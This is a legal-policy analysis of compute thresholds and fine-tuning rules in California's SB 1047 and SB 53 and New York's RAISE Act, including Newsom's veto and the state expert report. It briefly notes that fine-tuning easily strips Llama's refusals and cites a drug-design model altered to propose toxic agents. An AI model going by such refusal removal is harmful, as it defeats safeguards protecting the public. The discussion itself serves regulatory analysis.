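Some developers, such as Meta with Llama, publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. These "open-weight" developers objected to being held responsible for what other people did with their models.

Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that Meta trained Llama to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but that fine-tuning easily removes these refusals and Meta probably could not stop anyone from removing them. If Meta had to vouch for every altered version, it might be able to comply only by keeping the weights private. Some of the bill's supporters accepted that result.

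In May 2024 an industry coalition complained, in a letter on the website of the trade association SIIA (2024), that a model could count as hazardous under SB 1047 for abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it. In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In a joint letter of 8 August, Mozilla (2024), the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face asked for responsibility to be "tailored and proportionate". Representative Zoe Lofgren predicted, in an August letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats, that developers would stop releasing open models. She argued that this would hurt small companies, which depended on models that only large ones could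 afford to build.

Wiener changed the bill's definition of a derivative in stages. At first it covered any modified copy, however much further training the copy had received, and excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. A company that released a small part of what became a much larger model could have been responsible for all of it. Under the 5 June text, a model stopped being a derivative once fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. Mowshowitz welcomed this as the fix for the earlier draft's biggest problem. The new text also required developers to give fine-tuners enough information to work out whether they had passed 25 percent, which in practice meant revealing the original training compute.

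The Assembly committee's amendments then replaced the 25 percent threshold with the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. This spared developers the disclosure and helped the makers of very large models most. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the old rule would have shifted responsibility to the fine-tuner at 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the new figure. For a model trained with 10^26, the change was slightly worse for the original developer, because the old threshold was 2.5 × 10^25.

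The August amendments softened the standard of care and added the $10 million floor and the rule that a fine-tuner must do the whole amount alone. Another amendment excluded harms unless the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled them. Calvin gave the example of a malicious actor who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could have built the dangerous model just as easily from scratch. The original developer would not be liable in that case.

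MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Wiener maintained in September that developers were not responsible if someone tweaked an open model into what was effectively a different one. This was true only of very expensive tweaks. Removing a model's refusals, which Meta's defenders had worried about from the start, takes a tiny fraction of 3 × 10^25 operations. Even the bill's supporters read it as requiring the original developer to take reasonable care against this. The developer could not have used a license to pass the liability on to users, because the bill made such contract terms void.

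Mowshowitz thought this was right, arguing that a company should not release a model if it could not take reasonable care to stop the model from enabling a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. The amendments had narrowed the disagreement to cases where a powerful open model could make a disaster possible after only cheap fine-tuning. Open-weight developers had no technical way to rule out such cases, and the bill's supporters did not want to exempt such cases.

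## Newsom's veto and the expert report on thresholds

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate, but did not mention fine-tuning or open-weight models. He also enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In their June 2025 report, the experts agreed with him that training compute is a poor measure of danger on its own, but found that it could still serve as a first filter. Three months later, he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 1047.

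### The argument in the veto message

Newsom presented the debate as a choice. A law could select models by the cost and number of computations needed to develop them, or it could look at "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". His argument against the first option has four steps:

1. SB 1047 covers only the most expensive, largest-scale models.
2. Smaller, specialized models may turn out to be as dangerous or more so.
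3. The bill ignores whether a system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.
4. The public could therefore feel safer than it is, while strict standards apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

Newsom described the bill's scope accurately but gave no example of a dangerous small model. He could have cited an AI system for designing drugs that researchers altered in 2022 so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on the later bill. SB 1047 would not have covered that system, since even the largest models of early 2024 had probably been trained with only about 10^25 operations. The performance test that Wiener dropped in June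 2024 would probably have missed it too, because that test compared models' general abilities. A list of toxic molecules is still far from a weapon, however, because someone has to make the chemical and deliver it.

Newsom was also right that SB 1047 took no account of where a system was used, but this is a weaker objection given the harms the bill was meant to prevent. A general-purpose model sold for drafting emails can also answer questions about pathogens, so using it in a harmless setting does not make it safe. Rules based on where a system is used work better for harms that arise in that setting, such as an unfair hiring decision.

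The complaint about basic functions is also somewhat misleading. A business that used a covered model to summarize its emails would have had no duties under SB 1047. The law might have affected it indirectly, if the developer raised prices or withheld a model.

Newsom's complaints that the bill missed dangerous models and burdened harmless ones can both be true, because a test of size can miss a small dangerous model and catch a large harmless one. Lowering the size threshold would cover more of the dangerous models but also burden more of the harmless ones, and raising it would have the opposite effect. Fixing both errors would require a different test, which Newsom did not propose.

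He also wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI and to keep pace with the technology. He did not mention the annual updates to the 10^26 figure that SB 1047 already required, although those updates could not have replaced compute with another measure.

### Supporters' replies

In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, complained that, according to Newsom, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He was responding to Newsom's criticisms that the bill missed dangerous small models and overregulated large ones. Wiener's complaint shows that Newsom had left the direction of reform unclear, but it does not show that either criticism was wrong.

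Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped write it. This met Newsom's demand for evidence only in part, since it gave no reason for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. The same press release cited a survey in which 70 percent of AI researchers wanted AI research to give safety a higher priority. That finding may support having a law, but it is little help in deciding which models the law should cover.

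Wiener's office also described the bill as covering only "the most powerful AI systems, costing over $100 million to train". This treats cost as a sign of power, the assumption Newsom had questioned.

Supporters had a better answer on the burden. Before the veto, Senator Scott Wiener called the bill "light touch" in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line reply to the veto message, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that developers mostly had to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That was true of much of the bill, but it also had a shutdown requirement, annual audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who supported SB 1047, stressed the need for "legislation with real teeth". Newsom had taken the opposite view earlier in the month of the veto, telling a technology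 conference that the bill would have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*.

Neither Wiener nor the organizations that co-sponsored the bill answered the objection about high-risk settings. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor, argued that the veto was a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats could appear quickly. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, blamed the technology industry's influence.

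### Four kinds of threshold

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead the expert group. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any bill and did not recommend a numerical threshold. It examined what a threshold could measure and compared four kinds of threshold for AI with rules in other fields.

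| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Example from another field | The group's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Employers with at most 10 workers need not keep some injury records | Generally undesirable |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Factories need a permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry | Not to be used alone |
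| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, if the tests are trustworthy |
| Its impact | Number of commercial users | The EU has extra rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | Promising, but the data may be hard to get |

The group generally advised matching the threshold to the purpose of the law. A law meant to protect startups could exempt companies with low revenue or few employees. A law meant to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities could rely on tests of those abilities. A law aimed at widespread disruption could base its threshold on the number of users or on how people use a model, including for decisions about jobs, housing and criminal justice.

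The best match may not be practical, so the group also asked how early a developer can know its status, how easily it can measure the relevant quantity, and whether outsiders can check the result. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists and measure its impact only after release. By then, a duty to take care over the training data would come too late.

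Outside checks matter because a company that alone decides whether a law applies to it may decide that it does not. The group pointed to an earlier AI policy in New York that left this decision to companies and led to widespread "null compliance," in which outsiders could not tell whether a company that did nothing was breaking the rules or was not covered by them. SB 1047's dollar test also relied on the developer's own assessment.

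The group was most critical of general tests of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organization could build an influential and potentially risky model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might also count as small by number of employees. But a size test could cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

### The case for and against training compute

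Compute did better than company size on the practical questions. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute, that developers can estimate it in advance, and that the companies that run data centers may be able to verify it. Verification requires access to records of the computing. Outsiders with access to a model can more directly repeat a test of its abilities.

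Their objections concerned what the number means:

- Models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, use very different amounts of compute.
- More efficient methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold can soon go out of date.
- Training compute does not show how a developer releases a model or how people use it, which limits its value as a predictor of risk.
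- Developers increasingly improve results by using more compute when a model answers a question, which a count of training operations leaves out.
- Distillation and the use of AI-generated training data make it harder to decide which operations to count.

A model named in the report's introduction illustrates the efficiency problem. The group defined frontier models as the most capable foundation models, and its examples from March 2025 included QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 32 billion parameters. By the 6 × N × D estimate, a model of that size would need about 520 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^26 operations, more than five times as many as the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. QwQ-32B was therefore almost certainly below the threshold, though the experts considered it a frontier model.

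They nevertheless concluded that compute could help. If lawmakers used it at all, it might work best as an "initial filter", an easy way to find developers that deserve closer examination. Suppose a state asks the developers of all models above 10^26 operations to test for dangerous abilities. One model passes easily and faces no further duties, while another shows that it could help with a cyberattack and becomes subject to stricter rules. The state has used compute only to choose which models to test. But it would not test a dangerous model trained with 10^24 operations, so the filter would not resolve Newsom's concern about small models.

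SB 1047 had worked partly this way. It used compute and cost to determine which models a developer had to assess, and whether the developer could release them depended on the assessment. But after the Assembly removed the limited duty exemption, the duties on security, shutdown and audits applied to every covered model, even one that proved harmless.

*California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, reported that compute thresholds might be the "most attractive option" for policymakers. But the working group preferred compute only to other measures of development cost, such as the amount of data or money used, because those are hard to compare between developers. It did not rank compute above tests of a model's abilities or impact.

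The experts described SB 1047 as having a $100 million threshold and left out the accompanying condition of 10^26 operations, so their doubts about comparing monetary costs apply to only half of the bill's definition. Combining the two conditions still did not add the other kinds of evidence the experts recommended, because both measured the size of the same training run.

They cited the European Union's AI Act as an example of a better combination. By default, the act treats a model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the EU as a whole. The regulator can also consider other evidence, including the number of parameters, energy use, test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a risky model that the numerical thresholds miss. This arrangement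 could cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, but only after someone had noticed the model.

The group considered it essential to have a way to update thresholds, whatever lawmakers chose to measure. It wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the measure as well as change the numerical cutoff.

### Changes after the March draft

The group had published a draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. According to the group's summary, everyone who commented on compute thresholds accepted that they had significant flaws. Some still thought the thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly.

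Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, were among those who defended compute thresholds. Writing in a personal capacity from the Institute for Law & AI, they agreed with the draft that compute combined with other measures was better than a test of the developer. They argued that training compute still tracked ability well, since a model trained with more compute usually does better than one trained with less, even when both use the same amount of computing to answer a question. They wanted lawmakers to pair compute with tests of dangerous abilities, which they considered closer to the risk itself.

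They worried most that any threshold would go out of date. It could come to include large models that had proved safe, exclude efficient models that were dangerous, or both. They proposed regular reviews by an agency with enough expertise, and a statement of purpose in the law to stop the agency from extending the threshold to ordinary chatbots. In support, they wrote that the final draft of SB 1047 had no updating mechanism apart from the inflation adjustment. They were mistaken, because the bill required an annual review of the compute threshold.

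The final report partly addressed both groups' criticisms. Bommasani and colleagues strengthened their criticism of using compute alone and put more emphasis on updating thresholds. They also added discussion of distillation, more efficient training methods and the difficulty of regulating modified models. In a footnote, they suggested that a company that modifies a model might need different obligations from its original developer. SB 1047 had tried to solve this problem with its separate fine-tuning threshold. They did not adopt a detailed update procedure like the one Arnold and Bernardo had proposed.

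### How far the experts agreed with Newsom

The report supports Newsom's view that cost and scale are not enough, but not his treatment of counting computations and judging actual risks as alternatives. A law can use the count to decide which models to examine for risk.

The report supports only part of Newsom's argument about small models. DeepSeek and QwQ-32B show that a small company or a fairly small model can be near the frontier, but both examples concern general-purpose models, and Newsom had warned about specialized ones. The report was about foundation models, so its analysis of thresholds did not test that warning.

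The experts also included the setting in which people use a model among the possible measures of impact. But their advice to match the threshold to the law's purpose weakens Newsom's criticism of SB 1047, which was meant to prevent weapons attacks and other disasters. For that purpose, they favored tests of a model's abilities. The use of sensitive data or a role in hiring would matter more in a law on privacy or discrimination.

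Their view of evidence was closer to Wiener's. They argued that policy could rely on predictions without waiting for observed harm, just as nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They also reported that evidence of weapons risks had grown since the veto. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company warnings they cited came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which gives some support to regulating frontier models first, even if 10^26 operations is an imperfect way to identify them.

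They did not examine whether a compute threshold would give the public a false sense of security. That remained Newsom's prediction.

### What SB 53 took from the report

In SB 53's opening findings, the Legislature credits the working group with "sound principles" for AI policy. The table compares the eight principles in the report's summary with the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53.

| The group's principle | Does it appear in SB 53's findings? |
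|---|---|
| Use targeted measures that balance benefits and risks | Yes |
| Base policy on many kinds of evidence | No |
| Take care over early design choices, which shape later ones | No |
| Create incentives to protect consumers, use industry expertise and recognize good safety practices | Yes, word for word |
| Use transparency to improve accountability, competition and trust | Yes |
| Increase transparency through whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and public information | Yes, but without outside evaluations |
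| Monitor harm after release through incident reports | Yes |
| Fit thresholds to the law's goals and keep them adaptable | No |

The missing reference to outside evaluations fits the rest of the law, which does not require an independent audit. The findings also omit the advice on thresholds, but that advice influenced the law's working provisions. California's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year and consider the working group's three practical questions, slightly reworded: how early people can know whether the law covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

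The department can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 followed the report's advice on updating more closely. Under the July 2025 text, the attorney general would have redefined the law's scope by regulation from 2027, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that this could include tests of a model's abilities. (The committee also described the 10^26 threshold as operations per second, confusing a total with a speed.)

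At that hearing the committee quoted the experts' doubts about relying on compute, and Wiener agreed to add a revenue test, then set at $100 million. This was an odd response to a report that had warned against general tests of the developer. Combining the revenue and compute tests avoids one problem the experts had raised, because a large company in another industry stays outside the law unless it trains a very large model. It doesn't address the other problem, that a small company could have a dangerous model. For that problem, a second test based on the model's abilities would have fit the report better.

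Newsom signed SB 53, which suggests that he had objected more to the burden of SB 1047 than to its use of compute. SB 53 also had a 10^26 threshold and took no account of the setting in which people used a model, but its duties were much lighter.

The legislators acknowledged in the findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The finding creates no duty to act, whereas the July text required the attorney general to propose a way of managing such risks if they became substantial.

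The legislators' warning about what they might need to regulate next is also narrower than Newsom's, because it refers only to foundation models, which are designed for general use. A specialized system like the one that generated potential chemical warfare agents in 2022 is outside both that warning and the law's definition of a frontier model.

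## The SB 53 definition and New York's adoption of it

SB 53 regulates "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike SB 1047's definition, this one does not depend on the cost of the computing. New York enacted a definition close to SB 1047's in December 2025 and replaced it with SB 53's wording three months later. Once the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, both states will apply the same test, although New York's law excludes a few models that California's covers.

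### Three conditions and a number

The definition is in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. In AGORA's copy, subdivision (f) defines a foundation model as an AI model that meets all three of these conditions:

- "Trained on a broad data set."
- "Designed for generality of output."
- "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks."

Subdivision (i)(1) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Paragraph (i)(2) adds operations from the developer's later training to the total. A model trained with 10^27 operations would still fall outside the law if it met only two of the conditions for a foundation model.

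SB 53 does not explain how broad a data set must be or what makes tasks "distinctive". Its definition of a foundation model is worded much like the one in the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes foundation models as tools trained on data covering "a wide range of knowledge and skills" that developers can fine-tune for specific tasks. It contrasts generative AI with "predictive AI", such as Netflix's recommendations, which learns from small, specific data sets. A court interpreting the definition could consult this analysis but would not have to follow it.

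SB 53's whistleblower protections, which are in the Labor Code, use the term "foundation model" without a minimum number of operations, so they cover catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models. For example, if a company has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another with 10^25, it may not retaliate against an employee responsible for assessing serious risks who tells the attorney general that the smaller model is dangerous. The company does not, however, have to report a safety incident involving the smaller model to the state, although SB 53 encourages it to.

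### A chatbot, a video generator, a protein model and a weather model

Suppose a company trains each of these models with 2 × 10^26 operations, so that only the three conditions matter. The table gives the most likely answers.

| Model | Broad data set? | Generality of output? | Wide range of tasks? | Foundation model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video generator | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably |
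| Protein model | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |
| Weather model | Probably not | No | Probably not | No |

A chatbot model easily counts as a general model because it learns from text on every subject and can draft a contract, translate a poem or repair a program. The Assembly committee's examples of frontier models, which include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are all chatbot models. The law would still cover a company that fine-tuned such a model into a tax adviser and sold only that, because the company would already have trained a general model with more than 10^26 operations.

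The main doubt about the video generator is whether "generality of output" refers to the form of the output or its content, since the model produces only video but the video can show almost anything. Content seems the better reading, because a chatbot that writes only text also has a single form of output. It is less certain that the generator meets the adaptability requirement. Making advertisements, animating drawings and simulating traffic for self-driving cars are different jobs, but a developer could argue that they are all one task, making videos.

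A protein model learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins, often hundreds of millions of them from all kinds of organisms. A biologist would call that data set broad, though most other people wouldn't. Scientists can adapt such a model to predict a protein's shape, estimate the effect of a mutation or design an enzyme. But its output is hard to call general, because it is always a protein or information about one.

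The weather model learns from decades of wind, temperature and pressure measurements, and it predicts the same quantities. Some developers call such systems "foundation models". Microsoft uses the term for Aurora, which its researchers have adapted to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of cyclones. But whether a model qualifies depends on the statutory definition, and one that only forecasts physical conditions does not seem to be designed for generality. SB 53's findings mention wildfire forecasting and climate science among the benefits of AI, "including new advances in foundation models". This is weak evidence that weather models qualify, since the sentence is about AI as a whole.

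SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes, which complicates two of these answers. The law addresses catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and a powerful protein model is more relevant to those risks than a video generator, even though the video generator fits the wording better. A court might read "generality of output" broadly enough to cover the protein model, but that would leave the phrase with very little meaning. No California agency can settle the question by regulation, so it would probably remain open until the attorney general sued a developer over such a model.

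### SB 53 and SB 1047 compared

| Element | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Any AI model | Foundation models only |
| Operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Dollar test | Computing worth more than $100 million | None |
| Fine-tuning | A covered model becomes a new one after 3 × 10^25 more operations costing over $10 million | The developer's later training counts toward the 10^26 |
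| Derivatives | A separate category for copies and some modified versions | No such category |
| Power to change the number | A state agency, by regulation, with a board's approval | The Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |

SB 53 covers fewer types of model than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would also have covered the protein model and the weather model, because 2 × 10^26 operations cost well over $100 million at late 2026 prices.

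Because SB 53 has no dollar test, it could cover more models than SB 1047 would have as computing gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations one day cost $20 million, a startup that used slightly more computing than that to train a general-purpose model would be a frontier developer under SB 53, but SB 1047 would not have covered its model. SB 53 uses a separate revenue test to give small companies lighter duties.

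The drafters also avoided the gap in SB 1047 for cheap fine-tunes by dropping the category of derivatives, so a copy that someone fine-tunes for $200,000 no longer needs its own legal category.

SB 53's number is harder to change, as the last row of the table shows. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for public comments on the definitions. The department must send its recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. SB 53 directs it to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and to follow any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If the Legislature doesn't act on the recommendations, the number stays at 10^26.

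### How the definition changed during 2025

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January and that it was amended on 27 February and 27 March. The March version dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), it defined a "developer" as someone who had trained a foundation model with computing that cost at least $100 million. It set no threshold based on the number of computing operations.

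| Version | Term defined | Test | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Developer | Trained a foundation model with computing that cost at least $100 million | The Legislature |
| 8 July | Large developer | Trained, or began training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | The attorney general, from 2027 |
| 17 July | Large developer | The same, plus a revenue test | The attorney general, from 2027 |
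| 5 September | Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The Legislature, after advice |

By July, SB 53 required safety protocols and transparency reports, and a threshold of 10^26 operations had replaced the $100 million threshold. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out that SB 1047 and New York's bill, by contrast, had dollar thresholds.

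No committee analysis directly explains this change, but the record suggests some reasons. In their final report, which came out between the March and July versions, Bommasani and colleagues preferred compute to monetary cost because costs are hard to compare between developers. The Assembly committee quoted that passage in July. SB 1047 had used average market prices, which only partly solved the problem.

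Wiener wrote in the July analysis that companies training models with 10^26 operations "are spending hundreds of millions of dollars". If so, a $100 million test would exclude almost none of them, which is another possible reason for the change. The committee then proposed the revenue test to avoid burdening small startups, which had been the main purpose of SB 1047's dollar test. A revenue test fits that purpose better because it measures what a company can afford and does not depend on the price of computing.

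The July versions used 10^26 to identify companies, and a company that met that threshold also had duties for its other foundation models. Its safety protocol had to explain which models it left out because they posed no material catastrophic risk. The 5 September amendments moved the number into the new definition of a frontier model, so the main duties no longer applied to a developer's smaller models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for an 11 September hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns".

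The same amendments removed the attorney general's power to update the test and left updates to the Legislature. According to the September analysis, the Department of Technology may still recommend tests based on what models can do.

### How New York came to the same words

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, five days before California's experts published their final report and almost three months before SB 53 had a definition of "frontier model". The closest precedent for the RAISE Act's drafters was SB 1047. They used its two tests and added distilled models to the definition.

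SB 53 was already law when Governor Hochul acted on the RAISE Act in December. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed it with a memo setting out her concerns, on condition that lawmakers agreed to amend the act in 2026. The version the legislature had passed in June became law on 19 December, and because the condition was political, that version would have remained law if the legislature had not kept the agreement.

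The agreed changes are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced as S8828, and in an identical Assembly bill, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*. Section 2 repeals all of article 44-B of the General Business Law, which held the original act, and replaces it with a new article 44-B.

Much of the new article comes straight from SB 53. Both legislatures begin their findings by declaring that their own state "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation". But New York's findings omit California's statements about sparing smaller companies behind the frontier and about the risks those companies might pose later. A New York court would therefore have less guidance on why the legislature drew the line where it did.

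New York's definitions match those in SB 53. In the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), the online text of the statute, subdivision 6 defines a foundation model by the same three conditions, and subdivision 9 has the same 10^26 threshold and the same rule on later training. The doubts about protein models and video generators therefore apply in New York too.

| Element | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
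|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Section 22757.11(f) | Section 1420(6), same wording |
| More than 10^26 operations | Section 22757.11(i)(1) | Section 1420(9)(a), same wording |
| Later training | Section 22757.11(i)(2) | Section 1420(9)(b), same wording |
| Connection to the state | None stated | Developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Universities | No exception | New York universities exempt for academic research on AI models |
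| Regular advice on changes | Department of Technology, by 1 January 2027 and yearly after that | Office in the Department of Financial Services, yearly from 2028 |

### Where the two laws still differ

Section 1425 limits the New York law to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A model trained in Texas and sold to customers in Manhattan qualifies, so the limit will rarely exclude a commercial product. It matters more for models that a company uses only internally. If a company trains a model in California and only its staff there use it, New York's law does not apply, but SB 53 does.

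SB 53 has no such clause. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum chart, that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint reaching beyond California. But Cooley points out that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state, so a developer with few links to California could contest whether SB 53 applies to it.

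New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research on AI models. The exemption does not cover a New York university that trains a frontier model for a commercial product, or a university in another state. The law separately exempts Empire AI, a partnership that provides computing for research in New York. These exemptions have little practical effect while 10^26 operations cost about $190 million, but Empire AI could make them more important by pooling the resources of several institutions.

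Unlike California's regulator, the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law and can add reporting requirements where they would help safety and transparency. Gluck contrasts this direct rulemaking authority with California's system of recommendations. The office could perhaps clarify by rule what a "broad data set" is. It probably could not replace 10^26 with another number, because the legislature wrote that number into the statute and asked the office only to recommend updates.

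New York copied California's wording instead of referring to California's law, so if California's Legislature changes the threshold in 2027, New York's will stay at 10^26 until its own legislature changes it.

### Whether the original act was ever in force

The RAISE Act's original definitions were in force, at least on paper, for eight days. They took effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after the act became law, and Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March.

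The replacement ended this period in two steps. Section 3 changed the original act's starting date to 1 January 2027, and that change took effect immediately, according to the New York State Senate text. The repeal and the new article take effect when the original act does. On 1 January 2027, the original article will therefore come back into force and be repealed at the same moment, leaving only the new one.

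A lawyer could argue that an act already in force cannot start again, so the repeal and the new article, which take effect on the same date as the original act, would have applied as soon as Hochul signed. The online statute supports the later starting date, since it marks section 1420 "Effective January 1, 2027". Either way, the original definitions stopped applying on 27 March. The replacement does not mention violations committed during the eight days, and a case based on them would have relied on a text that both chambers had already voted to repeal.

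Many online descriptions of the RAISE Act are misleading because legal alerts from December 2025 to March 2026 often explain its original text. An alert is out of date if it describes a $100 million test for models, a "safety and security protocol", annual audits or fines of up to $30 million. Descriptions of the current law refer to a "frontier AI framework" and to "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in revenue.

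Some early accounts have the opposite problem. Gluck's chart, for example, describes the current definitions correctly but presents them as part of the bill Hochul signed on 19 December, more than three months before they became law. A citation to article 44-B could refer to either the original text or its replacement, because both have the same article number and name.

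## Adding later training to the original run

Under SB 53, the operations from every stage of a model's training count toward the 10^26 threshold. A model pretrained with fewer than 10^26 operations can therefore become a frontier model through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for later training. Adding up the operations is easy when one company does all the training and the total is far from 10^26. It is harder when the total is near the threshold or several companies have worked on the model, because the legislature did not define some of the main terms.

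### The wording

Under paragraph (i)(2) of SB 53's definitions, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total "shall include" the computing for the "original training run". It also covers later work that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", namely "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York's version of the rule, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), differs only in its cross-reference, so the same questions arise in both states.

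"Shall" makes adding later training compulsory, so a developer cannot count its pretraining alone. "Include" often introduces an incomplete list in a statute, so a court could add kinds of computing that the paragraph does not name. But paragraph (i)(1) is about the computing that trained the model, and answering customers' questions isn't training, even though it may take a great deal of computing.

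"Computing for" a training run seems to include more than the computing that shaped the final weights. When a run goes wrong, the developer sometimes returns to a copy saved a week earlier and repeats the work. The lost week's computing didn't shape the final weights, but the developer still did it for the run. If the lost week took 5 × 10^24 operations and the rest of the run took 9.7 × 10^25, the total is 1.02 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold only because it includes the lost week.

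The "original training run" is normally pretraining. The singular "run" seems to exclude small experiments and attempts that the developer abandoned before restarting from scratch. The phrase does not specify who must have done the original run, which matters when a company builds on somebody else's model.

"Any subsequent" training counts, with no minimum size and no time limit. If a company pretrains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and then trains it further with 3 × 10^25 every year, the total after two years is exactly 10^26. The model is not yet a frontier model, because the law requires more than 10^26. After three years the total is 1.3 × 10^26 and the model qualifies, although each stage used less than half the threshold.

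SB 53's phrase "other material modifications" covers work that might not count as fine-tuning, such as a second round of pretraining or merging the weights of two models. Zvi Mowshowitz wanted an SB 1047 draft to make clear that fine-tuning included further pretraining-style work. SB 53 does not define fine-tuning either, but because of the broader phrase, it matters less whether a change counts as fine-tuning.

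"Material" is undefined, and it is unclear whether it also limits fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. "Other" suggests that the legislature already considered both to be material, so all computing spent on them would count. A developer could reply that "other material modifications" implies that only material fine-tuning belongs on the list. The dispute would rarely matter if "material" referred to size, since a typical small fine-tune adds about a hundredth of a percent of the threshold, but it could matter if the word referred to effect. For example, a developer might spend 6 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning that barely improves a model pretrained with 9.6 × 10^25. The total of 1.02 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, but the developer could argue that the reinforcement learning was immaterial. Counting all of it seems the better reading, because "any" comes before the whole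 list and operations are much easier to measure than effects.

SB 53 defines "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "the developer". The term most naturally means whoever made the version in question, so if someone else downloads a model and fine-tunes a copy, that compute does not add to the original's total. Summaries tend to omit this point. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes modifications "applied to the model" without saying by whom, and the Future of Privacy Forum writes only of "cumulative compute" from initial training and later changes.

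The "preceding foundation model" doesn't have to be a frontier model or the developer's own, but it must be a foundation model. If a company builds a general model on top of a narrow image-recognition system, it is therefore doubtful whether the narrow system's training counts.

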